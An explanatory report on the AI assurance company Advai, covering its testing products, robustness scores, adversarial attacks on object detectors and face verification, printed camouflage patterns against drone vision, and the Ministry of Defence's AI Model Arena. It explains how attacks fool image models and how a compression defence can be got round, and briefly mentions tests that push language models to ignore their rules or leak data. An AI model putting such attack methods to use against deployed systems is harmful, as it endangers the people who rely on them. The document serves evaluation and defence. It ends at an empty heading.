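# Advai's tools for testing and assuring AI systems

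## What Advai sells and what its tools measure

Advai is a London company that tests other organisations' artificial intelligence (AI) systems and does not build models for sale. A customer gives Advai a model, or a way to send inputs to one, and Advai's staff and software search for inputs on which the model fails. People in the trade call this AI assurance, which means measuring whether an AI system is fit for a stated use and reporting the result so that others can justifiably rely on it, usually people who cannot inspect the model themselves, such as a manager signing off a purchase or a regulator. Most public information about Advai comes from the company or from bodies that fund or hire it.

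### From defence research to banks

Advai began in 2020, according to EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, whose machines Advai uses for large tests. EPCC names David Sully as chief executive and co-founder. EPCC's *Supercharging AI through an innovative data partnership* (2025) names Chris Jefferson as the other co-founder. Sully had spent more than ten years as a British diplomat, working partly on technology and arms control, according to a speaker's biography from the Singapore FinTech Festival.

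In Advai's first year, the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a Ministry of Defence body that funds outside research, paid it to develop ways of attacking and defending models that interpret images and text. DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better* (2025) says the early aim was to confuse a model without a person noticing anything odd. Later work with the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, produced printed patterns that disrupt image recognition. DASA credits its funding with creating Britain's first dedicated AI assurance capability. That may be right, but DASA is praising its own investment and doesn't compare Advai with any other organisation.

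Advai then took on civilian work. In December 2023 the government's AI Safety Institute, set up that year to test advanced models, gave it a 25-day contract worth £30,000, listed in BidStats' *AI Safety Institute* (2023). A larger contract followed in September 2025, when the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, hired Advai to support AI Live Testing, a scheme in which firms try out AI applications with the regulator's help. The contract notice, the FCA's *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), gives the value as £280,560 before tax. The first group of firms included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Barclays, Experian and UBS joined the second, which began testing in April 2026. The FCA (2026) plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. Although the scheme shows that a regulator chose Advai, it provides no evidence of how well the tests work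 until that evaluation is published.

### Three products, and a name that changed its meaning

Advai first sold its services as three steps.

In Advance, the discovery step, Advai's specialists spend a month to six weeks studying what AI an organisation has and talking to the people responsible for it. They then write a report on readiness, risks and priorities. This description comes from *Advai Advance*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD says it neither vets nor endorses what it lists, so the entry counts as Advai's account of itself.

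The second product, Versus, is a set of testing tools for developers. London Tech Week's *Advai* page describes it as built with Python, the usual programming language of machine learning. Developers connect it to the pipeline in which they train, release and maintain their models. Advai lists tests for bias, security weaknesses and gaps in training data, along with red-teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it as an opponent would. Versus also helps to set operational boundaries, the conditions beyond which a model is too likely to fail. According to Advai's *Assurance is the key to successful AI adoption*, Advai can either train a customer's developers to run the tests or choose and run them itself as a packaged service.

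Insight was the third step, a dashboard for managers. In a case study on the government's website, Advai says it turns technical measures of risk into something non-technical staff can act on. The OECD's *Advai Insight* also places it after Advance and Versus.

Advai has since extended the Insight name to its whole service. In its 2024 entries for the British government's cloud catalogue, Advai sold the service as "Advai INSIGHTS" but still used Versus for the technical user's view and Insight for the business user's. By April 2026, a pre-release copy of Advai's website called the whole product "the Advai Insight Platform" and divided it into two parts that customers can use separately or together. Before a model goes live, AI Testing compares candidate models and runs stress tests, including attempts to make a language model ignore its rules or leak private data. Once the model is live,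 AI Monitoring tracks inputs and outputs, checks that existing controls still work, and sends alerts to the customer's own security or messaging software when it detects drift, a gradual change in the data or in the model's behaviour.

Other pages of the same pre-release site keep the old three steps, so the change of name is incomplete. In documents from before about 2024, "Advai Insight" means a dashboard. In documents from 2026, it probably means the whole set of tools.

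### One job from start to finish

Suppose a customer has a model that sorts photographs into categories and wants to know how easily it goes wrong. The customer has 1,000 test photographs with the correct category attached to each. (The customer is invented. The steps come from Advai's website and its catalogue entries.)

Advai first finds out how the customer's systems fit together, what rules apply and how much risk the customer will accept. Its engineers then connect the testing tools and the model to the customer's development environment, either on the customer's own machines or in the cloud. Customers cannot install the service itself through the application programming interface (API), which programs use to send requests to each other. Advai requires a set of installation scripts to run first.

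The customer then sets up a configuration that specifies the model, data and tests, and can start the job in a few ways. The simplest is to use the web page, once an administrator has approved the user's account. A developer's program can also submit a configuration or request a test through the API, so the test can be repeated automatically each time the model changes. In 2024, the API accepted only testing tasks, apart from a separate connection for guardrails, which are checks that block or change a language model's unwanted inputs or outputs. Customers who needed anything more had to ask Advai to open further connections.

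The third route is the command line, where a user types instructions. The user can load a configuration from the database or supply a new one as a file, and can run the test on data from a local disk or from the platform. The command line cannot track a job's progress or manage datasets, models or users.

Results appear in the browser, and users can download them through expiring links as spreadsheet-style tables, structured data files or images. For the invented customer, the most important result is that the model labelled 920 of the 1,000 photographs correctly before the attack and 610 after it.

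### What the numbers mean

Those counts measure robustness, which is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs are disturbed, unusual or chosen by an attacker. Advai uses nearly the same definition. It also points out that developers mostly tune models for accuracy on a fixed set of test data, which guarantees little once conditions change.

A model can fail in two different ways. A natural vulnerability is a failure under conditions a person could foresee, such as fog, rotation or poor light. To find one, a tester applies the disturbance to the test photographs and counts the new errors. An adversarial attack is an input that somebody has deliberately altered to make the model fail, often so slightly that people do not notice. In the usual mathematical form, the tester takes a photograph x with correct label y and searches for a small alteration δ that makes the model's error on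 x + δ as large as possible, while keeping the size of δ below a fixed limit ε. A model that copes well with fog may still fail under such an attack, because random disturbances rarely produce the worst possible change.

The search method depends on how much of the model the tester can see. In white-box testing, the tester can see the model's internals, and so can calculate how each pixel affects the error and adjust the pixels accordingly. In black-box testing, the tester sees only inputs and outputs. One common method is to build the attack against a different model and try it on the target, since attacks often work on more than one model. Advai's *Research overview* describes its black-box assessments as "transferable, one-shot attacks" that need only API access and very few inputs and outputs. It says white-box access can range from partial to full sight of the model, its design and its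 data, and that fuller access gives a more nuanced picture of strengths and weaknesses. A good black-box result is therefore less reassuring than a good white-box one if the attackers a customer fears might obtain the model.

Standard formulas turn the counts into scores. The definitions below follow HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for an open library of attack tests. The last score, which HEART calls adversarial accuracy, requires one more count. Of the 610 photographs that the model got right after the attack, 598 were among the original 920.

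| Score | Formula | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | right before the attack ÷ all items | 920 ÷ 1,000 = 0.92 |
| Robust accuracy | right after an attack on all items ÷ all items | 610 ÷ 1,000 = 0.61 |
| Accuracy on initially correct items | right both before and after ÷ right before | 598 ÷ 920 = 0.65 |

The attack made 322 correct answers wrong. It also accidentally corrected 12 of the model's 80 wrong answers, which explains the difference between 610 and 598. A real attacker who can choose when to act would leave those 12 photographs alone, so the model's accuracy against such an attacker is 598 in 1,000, or just under 0.60.

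The score of 0.65 is the easiest to misread. It is the share of the model's correct answers that stayed correct under attack, so it is meaningful only alongside clean accuracy. A bad model can score very well. If a model is right on only 500 of 1,000 photographs, and stays right on 450 of those under attack, it scores 0.90 even though it gets more than half of all the photographs wrong under attack.

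The attacked scores also mean little without the strength of the attack. HEART's documentation recommends reporting performance against the attacker's effort, such as the size of the alteration or the number of queries. A weak attack makes any model look robust, and this has repeatedly misled researchers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers had quickly shown most proposed defences to be incorrect, and they attributed much of this to the difficulty of testing properly. The 0.61 in the example is therefore an upper limit, since a better attack of the same size could lower it, and no attack a tester tries can prove that the model is safe.

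Advai's product pages do not explain whether it calculates its scores this way. Advai advertises a full bank of robustness metrics in Versus but gives no formula for any of them, and only clients can access its library of tests. Such secrecy is normal for a company, and Advai may well use the standard definitions. A buyer who receives a robustness score should still ask which attack produced it, at what strength, and what the score is a percentage of.

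### Price, terms and the claim of no equivalents

The clearest public price for Advai's tools is in G-Cloud 14, an edition of the government's cloud catalogue in which Advai placed two entries. Both list a price of £30,000 per licence per month, or £360,000 a year, with no free trial and no discount for educational bodies. On-site support costs extra. The AI Safety Institute's 25-day contract in 2023 was worth £30,000, the same as one month's licence, though it was made under an earlier edition of the catalogue.

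For that money the customer gets hosting on Amazon Web Services with data stored in the United Kingdom, or installation on its own premises. Advai holds Cyber Essentials Plus, a British certificate for basic security controls that involves an outside technical check. When it wrote the entries, it did not hold ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, but expected to gain that certificate between June and August 2024. The entries do not record whether it did. Some of its staff have security clearance up to Developed Vetting, the level for frequent access to top secret material, which will matter more to a defence buyer than either certificate.

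These terms are now out of date. The Government Commercial Agency's *G-Cloud 15* replaced the old catalogue on 6 August 2026, and G-Cloud 14 was due to expire on 28 October, according to IT Channel Oxygen's *5 fun facts as G-Cloud 15 goes live* (2026). Web searches found no Advai entry in the new catalogue, but it lists more than 50,000 services, so they could easily have missed one. Anyone budgeting for Advai's tools will need a current quotation.

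Advai also told buyers in both G-Cloud 14 entries that there were "no known market equivalents for stress testing and red teaming AI". Taken literally, this was wrong when Advai wrote it. IBM had released its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free Python library of attacks on machine learning models and defences against them, in 2018. HEART extends that toolbox for people who test and evaluate models, and covers image classifiers and object detectors. *URET* (2023) introduced another toolkit for generating attacks and cites two older ones, Counterfit and AdverTorch.

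Advai was not the only company selling such work. Mindgard, which came out of Lancaster University in 2022, offers automated testing of AI systems against hundreds of attack scenarios, according to Lancaster University's *Mindgard Ltd* page. The government's own catalogue has also listed Naimuri's *AI Assurance*, which offers stress-testing data and red-teaming to government customers. When the FCA advertised its AI Live Testing contract, it received 141 tenders and took seven to the final stage, according to the award notice on Find a Tender. That contract was for consultancy, and many of the bidders may have been poor matches, but the market appears to have more than one supplier.

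The free toolkits are libraries for programmers, so somebody still has to choose the attacks, connect the model, judge whether the attacks were strong enough and explain the results to people who will never read the code. Advai sells that labour, together with a dashboard, monitoring and security-cleared staff. An organisation without its own specialists could reasonably pay for this.

Sully has also claimed a technical advantage. In QinetiQ's *TechWatch Live Q&A*, an undated interview with the defence company, Sully called the method "chaos-testing" and said that it finds a model's weak categories without anyone having to guess the problem first. Sully was contrasting it with tools that explain a model's decisions. The method differs much less from attack toolkits, which also search automatically for harmful inputs. Advai could show an advantage by running its attacks and IBM's on the same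 model, at the same strength, and publishing both robust accuracies. Its product pages contain no such comparison.

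## Attacks on image recognition: object detectors and face verification

A change too small for a person to see can flip a model's output because the model adds up many inputs, and an attacker can push all of them in the harmful direction at once. In the simplest case, a linear model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and outputs "car" if the total is above zero. If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, the most damaging attack lowers every input with a positive weight by ε and raises every input with a negative weight by ε. These changes all reduce the total, which falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

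With 1,000 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the shift is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2. A photograph that scored 0.1, and so counted as a car, now scores −0.1. Random changes of the same size would have little effect because they mostly cancel out. The typical shift would be about 0.006, some thirty times smaller. This gap grows with the number of inputs, and even a small colour photograph has several hundred thousand.

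Many image recognition models behave almost linearly over small changes to their input, although they are not linear overall. Advai's *Assurance through Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists this among the reasons attacks work. An attacker with white-box access uses the gradient, which measures how much each pixel currently affects the error, instead of fixed weights. The usual method takes a small step in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient and repeats, limiting each pixel's total change to ε.

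Attacks built on one model often work on another because models that learn the same task from similar pictures rely on similar features. In the linear example, suppose a second model has weights of the same size, and 800 of the 1,000 have the same sign as in the first. The original attack then pushes the second model's score down through 800 inputs and up through 200, for a net downward shift of 0.12. If only half the signs matched, the shift would be zero. So when an attack built on one model fails on another, the tester learns that the two models differ, but learns little about how the (second) target model would cope with an attack built for it.

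### The 2024 study of object detectors

An object detector finds each object in a picture, draws a box around it and names it. An attack can make the detector miss or misname an object, misplace the box or report something that isn't there. In April 2024 Advai published its tests of five open-source detectors. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, sponsored the work and oversaw its strategy.

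Carruthers (2024), in *Uncovering the Vulnerabilities of Object Detection Models*, names three of the five: Faster R-CNN, DETR and YOLOv5. Advai took photographs from COCO, a large public collection, and changed each pixel by 1% of its range, or between two and three steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. DETR held up best, followed by Faster R-CNN and then YOLOv5, though Carruthers warns that the order could change in other situations. The results are charted as mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false reports, but the text gives no scores.

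Advai also tried JPEG compression as a defence. Compression shrinks an image file by discarding fine detail, where much of an attack lies. A user could compress every incoming image to filter out attacks, or run the detector on both the original and a compressed copy and treat a large disagreement as a sign of tampering. Advai set a cutoff for that disagreement and found that mAP rose as it removed the images with the largest disagreements. Carruthers calls the method highly effective and thinks it promising because compression is hard to include in the gradient calculation, but concedes that it may work less well against attackers who don't need gradients.

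That was optimistic even in 2024. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (2016) had found that compression often undid small alterations but failed against larger ones, and could not provide security by itself. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) then showed how to get around the obstacle Carruthers relied on. Its attack compressed the image as normal but calculated the gradient as if compression had changed nothing, which beat the defence on image classifiers. The paper did not test Advai's comparison of two predictions, but an attacker who knows about the comparison could look for an alteration that fools the detector both times.

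The filter may still stop attackers who haven't prepared for it. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) examined a recent attack that cut DETR's mAP from 80.3% on unaltered images to 13.2%. Resizing the attacked images to their original dimensions was alone enough to bring it back to 66.6%.

The same benchmark gives context for Advai's ranking. Winter and colleagues ran four attacks on seven detectors, all trained on COCO and tested on another public dataset. The table covers five of the detectors and two of the attacks. EBAD tries to make a detector mislabel objects, while OSFD distorts the features detectors rely on and causes errors of every kind. Each attack column gives the percentage of its original mAP that the detector lost, and the heading names the model the researchers used to build the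 attack.

| Detector | mAP before attack (%) | Lost to EBAD, built on YOLOv3 (%) | Lost to OSFD, built on YOLOv3 (%) | Lost to OSFD, built on Mask R-CNN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 91.3 | 67.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 79.3 | 72.5 | 90.7 | 89.8 |
| DETR | 80.3 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| YOLOX | 87.5 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 76.1 |
| DINO | 89.6 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 40.2 |

DETR beats Faster R-CNN under EBAD, as it did in Advai's tests, but the two do equally badly under OSFD. Advai's finding that "DETR is the most resilient" therefore applies to one attack at one strength. The OSFD results do not contradict it, since OSFD changed pixels by up to seven steps and the photographs were different. A buyer in 2026 would be looking at newer detectors anyway.

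DINO, one of the newer detectors, looks far safer. Like DETR, it is a transformer, a design that uses attention to weigh every part of an image against the others. But Winter and colleagues never built an attack specifically for DINO, and they acknowledge that this explains part of its good result. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) partly addresses this gap. It confirms that attacks made for older designs transfer poorly to transformers, then introduces one that targets the attention mechanism directly, using image changes too small to notice. The attack made detection collapse in both main kinds of transformer detector. Someone who can obtain a copy of such a detector should therefore expect to break it, even if it scored well against attacks made for other models.

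### Patterns on real objects

The attacks above alter the image after the camera has taken it, so the attacker needs access to the file or the video feed. Advai demonstrated such an attack to a military audience in 2024 at Defence Cyber Marvel, a British army cyber exercise. *Advai’s Day Out Teaching the Military how to Exploit AI Vulnerabilities* (Carruthers, 2024) describes how Captain Abbygayle Kirtley set up a model to recognise people in the room, then computed an image overlay that stopped the model from recognising them but left the picture looking the same to the audience.

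A printed pattern sits on the object, so using one doesn't require access to the feed. The designer can make the pattern as conspicuous as the situation allows, but can change only the area it covers. The pattern also has to work after it is printed and then captured by a camera at different angles, at different distances and in different light. According to *AdvScene* (2026), designers commonly simulate many such views by randomly varying rotation, size and brightness, and search for the pattern that works best across all of them. They also penalise colours that a printer can't reproduce.

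By April 2025, Advai had nearly finished a second phase of such work with Dstl, the Ministry of Defence laboratory. Sully told DASA that a drone's software might mistake a van for a tree or miss a vehicle. By then Advai could make whole textures as well as patches, with or without access to the target model, and could make them resemble existing patterns so that they did not stand out. DASA published no test figures.

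*3D Adversarial Camouflage*, a former Advai researcher's personal web page, gives a few more details, though it does not mention Dstl and may describe a different project. The team aimed to make vehicle camouflage that still looked military to a person but hid the vehicle from detectors in the YOLO and Faster R-CNN families. They tested it at different camera heights, resolutions and projections. The researcher claims the highest success rate ever recorded for a physical attack on object detectors, but a confidentiality agreement covers the evidence.

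Even with the data, that record would be hard to establish. Winter and colleagues left physical attacks out of their benchmark because nobody can standardise printing, lighting and camera angle well enough to reproduce the results. Independent work makes the general claim believable. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that digitally applied camouflage cut average precision by at least 47.1% on detectors it was not designed against. In a modest physical test, the researchers projected the camouflage onto model vehicles, photographed them with a smartphone and saw detection confidence clearly fall.

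Armies are already trying cruder versions of these attacks. Russian trucks in Ukraine now carry zebra stripes meant to confuse machine vision, according to RNL's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a bulletin from a navigation laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin. The laboratory's Todd Humphreys attributes any effect to unfamiliarity, since few striped trucks appear in training data. An attack that relies on unfamiliarity doesn't need an optimised pattern, and it is easier to counter, because defenders can photograph striped trucks and retrain their models on the images.

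### The security-industry case

Advai worked for a client in the security industry whose detector needed to find many kinds of object in busy, poor-quality images and to withstand manipulation. Unfamiliar inputs were a large part of the problem. *Assuring Computer Vision in the Security Industry* (Carruthers, 2023) describes what Advai did, but withholds the client's name and gives no figures.

Advai first screened the labelled training data and found that it was unbalanced, represented some things poorly and contained misleading labels. It then altered the images to test how recognition suffered outside the range of the training data, and found that some objects and situations were vulnerable. *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* gives foggy days in California as an example of this kind of failure. They are rare, so a model trained there has few examples to learn from.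 A developer can compensate by adding artificial fog to clear photographs. Finally, Advai analysed how an attacker might extract information from the system, and found material that could let a user reverse-engineer the model or work out the client's business logic.

The first two steps led Advai to recommend adding training data, handling unusual cases better, labelling objects that belong to no category, and giving the system a way to recognise when a situation is outside its scope. For the third step, Advai advised the client to secure the physical container that holds the AI, which would also help stop attackers from obtaining the model.

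Advai admits that making a model more resilient may reduce its accuracy. *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) shows how large the loss can be. An ordinary Faster R-CNN detector scored 80.4 for average precision on unaltered images and 0.1 under attack. After standard adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacked images, it scored 58.5 on unaltered images and 19.0 under attack. The paper's improved training method gave 69.7 and 32.2. A client who rarely faces attacks might reasonably decide against adversarial training and spend the money on preparing the model for foggy images instead.

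### Face verification and the choice of a supplier

Face verification compares a new picture of someone with a stored one and accepts the person if the two are similar enough. Many systems add a liveness check, meant to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* describes testing whether one such system could detect attempts to get past these checks and resist manipulated or fake images. Advai found that features such as beards, glasses and sex-based characteristics unduly influenced the model. It recommended more diverse training data and produced a comparative rating for non-technical readers. The case study reports no error rates, so readers can't tell how large the effect of these features was.

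*Adversarial Attacks for Facial Verification Systems*, by the researcher who wrote about the camouflage project, describes a face verification test at Advai. It may be the same job, though neither account names the client. The target was a commercial platform, one of the most widely deployed in Britain, and the testers had no access to its internals. They tested whether a subtly altered image could pass as a specific other person. The strongest attacks succeeded, and also worked on other companies' commercial systems. The figures are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the attacks worked on most attempts or a few. The page also does not report whether the altered images passed a liveness check.

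Advai sells a related service to organisations choosing between identity-verification suppliers. It runs the same tests on each supplier, focusing on the weaknesses that matter most to the buyer. Advai says it can evaluate document checks, face matching, liveness detection and fraud models, and it checks whether skin, eye or hair colour unduly influences the results. The buyer gets a comparison of the suppliers' speed, accuracy and resistance to attack.

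Testing on fresh, unaltered photographs is the direct way to measure how often a system turns away legitimate customers, which a buyer also needs to know, so the sales page goes too far in dismissing tests on sample photographs as inadequate. Advai is more careful in *Advanced Evalution of AI-Powered Identity Verification Systems*, where it does not claim to cover the full scope of vulnerabilities but believes it "could successfully tackle a handful" of them. That wording reads like an offer of future work, yet Carruthers (2024), in *A Look at Advai’s Assurance Techniques as Listed on CDEI*, includes this entry among three that rest directly on client cases. Carruthers also notes that the government does not endorse the methods in the portfolio containing these entries.

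Any such comparison soon goes out of date. Biometric Update's *If AI changes identity fraud every month* describes a hypothetical supplier that passes an independent evaluation in January and by June faces forged documents and deepfakes that the evaluation didn't cover. Advai acknowledges that its assessments may need frequent updates and could slow down a purchase, so a buyer should budget for repeat tests.

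### From test results to an operational boundary

To set an operational boundary, a tester applies a disturbance at increasing severity, measures accuracy at each level and finds the level at which accuracy drops below the customer's requirement.

A hypothetical model that reads parcel labels is right 95% of the time when the label is upright, 90% when it is rotated by 15 degrees and 70% at 30 degrees. The customer requires 85%, so the limit is between 15 and 30 degrees. A straight line between the two measurements would put it just under 19 degrees, but accuracy might stay above 85% until 25 degrees and then drop sharply, or it might drop at 16. Until somebody tests more angles, 15 degrees is the highest limit the results support.

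The measured boundary also depends on the size of the test. If the tester used only 100 labels at each angle, a measured accuracy of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 83%, which fails the requirement. A model that copes with 15 degrees of rotation and poor light separately may not cope with both together. The boundary also helps only if the live system measures the angle and sends doubtful parcels to a person.

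The customer has to supply the 85% figure. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* lists the need for internal expertise to match failures to the organisation's appetite for risk as one of the method's limitations. The method suits deliberate attacks less well than rotation, because an operator can keep tilted parcels away from the model but cannot measure how hard an opponent is trying.

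### How much an attack test can establish

In the same document, Advai calls adversarial testing "the gold standard for stress-testing AI systems" and claims that it confirms the precise conditions in which a system becomes unreliable. Advai also concedes that the testing "is not exhaustive" and might miss scenarios, especially when conditions change quickly. The concession is more accurate than the claim, since a high score may only mean that the attacks were weak.

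In one extreme case, Li and colleagues retested a defended detector whose developers had reported an average precision of 41.5 under attack. They used the developers' own code and trained model, kept the same limit on pixel changes and altered only the size of the steps that the attack took towards that limit. The score fell to 0.7, below the 1.3 of a detector with no defence. The defence had relied on a component that detected heavily altered images, but this component failed to detect an attack made in a series of small steps.

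Such errors are common. Talluri (2026) reports in *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models in 2020 with a stronger set of attacks and measured lower robustness in all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. In Talluri's own tests on small images, models' robustness to the worst of several kinds of alteration was 23.5 points below their average across those kinds. This gap also counts against Advai's claim, in its security-industry entry, that adversarial tests reliably measure resistance to natural disturbances. The entry includes no data to support the claim, and a customer worried about fog should ask for a test that includes it.

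In the article on the military exercise, Carruthers writes that Advai's researchers "have never once failed to find an exploitable weakness" in an AI system. If so, a buyer cannot choose between two models by whether a weakness was found, because both will have one. The buyer needs to know how much effort the attacker needed to find each weakness.

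## The AI Model Arena: comparing suppliers' models for the Ministry of Defence

A buyer has to put two suppliers' models through the same tests to find out which is harder to break. The Ministry of Defence first did this independently in a trial that the Royal Navy ran with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a Home Office unit that brings in outside companies to work on public bodies' data problems. That trial led to the AI Model Arena, a platform on which suppliers' models compete at a task the ministry sets.

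The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, published in November 2025, mentions the trial briefly but does not give the task, the number of models or the results, and searches found no fuller account. *Proving the value of the Royal Navy's AI roadmap*, from the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), says ACE also helped the Navy explore predictive maintenance and defences against drones, but connecting either project to Advai's trial would be a guess. So the ministry has compared models in this way before, but outsiders can't tell whether the comparison led it to better models.

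ACE has published more about a similar exercise for the Joint Maritime Security Centre, whose operators watch Britain's coastal waters. The centre wanted to merge overlapping signals from radar and ships' transponders into a single track for each vessel. The Accelerated Capability Environment's *ACE Annual Review 2024-25* (2025) describes how ACE had several companies try this on real historical data in a secure test environment. The trials showed that no single product would meet the centre's needs and that it needed a modular system, so it rewrote its requirements before buying anything. A leaderboard could miss a finding like that because it ranks entries against criteria the buyer has already set.

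### From a supplier's model to the leaderboard

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC), which supports the use of AI across the ministry, developed the Arena with Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund (NSSIF), a government fund that invests in technology with security uses. *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), on Advai's website, explains how the Arena works.

A defence customer first defines a task, such as detecting objects in images or retrieving information. Advai works with the customer to design tests that will produce the evidence needed for a purchase. Suppliers then submit trained models through a common API, and every model undergoes the same tests. The results go to a secure dashboard with live leaderboards. The dashboard also gives the ministry a record to cite if anyone questions its decision.

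Suppliers receive feedback and can improve their models. The Ministry of Defence expects to assess up to 100 models at once and narrow the field in phases. The best models go forward to one of the ministry's schemes for adopting new technology, where they still undergo fuller testing before deployment.

"Identical tests" are easy to arrange for fog or rotation, since every model can receive the same altered photographs, but harder for attacks. If Advai gives every model the same attacked images, those that resemble the model used to build the attack will tend to be affected most, as YOLOv3 was in Winter and colleagues' benchmark. It would be fairer to attack each model separately, with the same method and the same limit on effort, although the altered images would then differ between models. To do that, Advai would need either access to each model's internals or permission to query it many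 times. Fawcett does not explain which approach the Arena takes, or how much of a submitted model Advai can see.

### How the weights choose the winner

The ministry judges models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, using defence requirements such as JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI. Fawcett defines the last three by the conditions in which a model should behave consistently:

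- **Reliability:** normal or expected conditions.
- **Robustness:** "edge" conditions, at the limits of what the model should handle.
- **Security:** adversarial conditions, in which somebody is trying to make the model fail.

Robustness is defined more narrowly here than usual, since the usual definition includes attacks. Fawcett does not define performance, but it presumably means how well the model does the task. Performance needs a separate score because a model can be consistent but useless. For example, a detector that never reports a vehicle behaves the same way in all weather but misses every vehicle.

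Someone then has to use several scores to choose a model. Suppose three models look for vehicles in aerial photographs. They are equally reliable, so the example leaves out reliability scores. The first three columns of scores show the percentage of photographs each model gets right with unaltered images, in poor conditions and after an attacker has altered the images. The last two columns combine those scores using different weights.

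| Model | Performance | Robustness | Security | Weighted 60/30/10 | Weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94 | 70 | 30 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| B | 90 | 82 | 50 | 83.6 | 74.0 |
| C | 84 | 78 | 72 | 81.0 | 78.0 |

Model B ranks first if performance counts for 60%, robustness for 30% and security for 10%, and Model C ranks first if the three count equally. Model A is the most accurate on unaltered photographs but ranks last under both sets of weights. A modest change from 60/30/10 to 50/30/20 is enough to put C ahead of B, by 79.8 to 79.6.

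The weights can be based on the conditions expected in service. If 60% of the photographs a model processes will be ordinary, 30% will show poor conditions and 10% will be under attack, then the 60/30/10 score is the share it should get right overall. A customer could estimate the first two figures from weather records and past missions. The third depends on an opponent, who will attack more often after discovering that attacks work, so an estimate based on past experience will probably be too low.

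A customer could set minimum scores instead, but would still face the same choice. Requiring 60% under attack leaves only C, while requiring 88% on unaltered photographs eliminates it. Neither the ministry's announcement nor Fawcett's article gives the Arena's weights or minimum scores. The customer should set these before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards to pick the winner.

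### Launch and the drone-swarm competition

The ministry wanted the Arena to be live by DAIC Connect, an event in March 2026. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the Arena went live that month. Searches found no confirmation from the ministry, but the Arena was in use by 3 September, when the ministry's *UK4 Notice* invited suppliers to a "new competition" on it.

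The ministry's Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce sponsored the competition to find computer vision for autonomous drones that would support land operations as part of an AI-enabled swarm. Suppliers had to register on the Arena and on the ministry's Commercial X Dynamic Market, a list of suppliers qualified to bid. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy of the notice on a site that tracks tenders, gives a value of £2.5 million and a closing date of 15 September.

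The notice set out an indicative timetable:

| Stage | Dates | What suppliers would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 September to 11 October 2026 | Submit models for testing on a military object detection task |
| 2 | 14 to 30 October 2026 | Work with military users and develop models on increasingly representative data |
| 3 | Early 2027 | If selected, develop models rapidly and show that they suit continued joint work |

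The ministry promised to judge suppliers on how their models performed, "rather than on written proposals alone". It deferred details of the Stage 1 dataset and scoring method to an information session for suppliers on 9 September, with a recording available on request. The public description therefore omits how many images the test used, whether suppliers could see them beforehand, and how much robustness and security counted towards the score. It also omits the tester's name, so Advai's part in this competition is inferred from its role in building the platform. Evaluation was due to begin after Stage 2, and searches found no published result or number of entrants.

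The dates give some evidence of speed. Stage 1 was due to end on a Sunday and Stage 2 to begin the following Wednesday, which left two working days to decide who went through. With many entrants, that would be realistic only if scoring were automatic.

The Arena's future is less certain. *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls it a "working pilot" and finds that it lacks a permanent footing, a published plan for suppliers to work towards, and a way to feed its results into later monitoring. Monitoring matters because a model that tested well can fail six months into service as its surroundings change. CSIS recommends protected funding, secure facilities for classified tests, and using Arena results as a baseline for checking models after deployment.

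Hogan Lovells describe a fictional case of a problem that more testing before deployment would not solve. A defence organisation buys a tool to sort sensor data, a contractor connects it to another system, and the tool's output contributes to a decision about where to send a drone. Testing the tool for its original purpose would not have covered that use. The ministry may catch some problems like this early in the swarm competition, because it plans to improve the models with feedback from live exercises.

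### Twenty times more models in half the time

Fawcett claims that the Arena lets organisations evaluate "up to 20 times more models, in half the time", for less than the cost of a traditional pilot. That would mean up to 40 times as many models a month. Fawcett gives no model count, duration or cost for either the Arena or the pilots it would replace. The article appeared on 24 November 2025, about four months before the planned launch, so the figures must come from the Navy trial, Advai's other work or a forecast.

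The claim may be based on a traditional pilot comparing about five models, since the ministry's stated maximum of 100 is 20 times that. If so, the claim describes the platform's capacity rather than its actual use.

Advai is probably right that automation makes large comparisons cheaper, because most of the work goes into designing the tests. Suppose the design costs £100,000 and each model costs £1,000 to test. A competition with 100 models costs £200,000, or £2,000 per model. With five models it costs £105,000, or £21,000 per model. The saving depends on having many models to compare, and a specialised military task may not attract that many.

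The comparison with a pilot is also uneven, because a pilot usually gives a system to its users, while the Arena screens models before what the Ministry of Defence calls "more comprehensive testing". In the same announcement, the ministry predicts that the approach will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". It could check this by putting several of the Arena's models through full trials, including a few that ranked low, and seeing whether they ranked in the same order.

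### Tuning to the test

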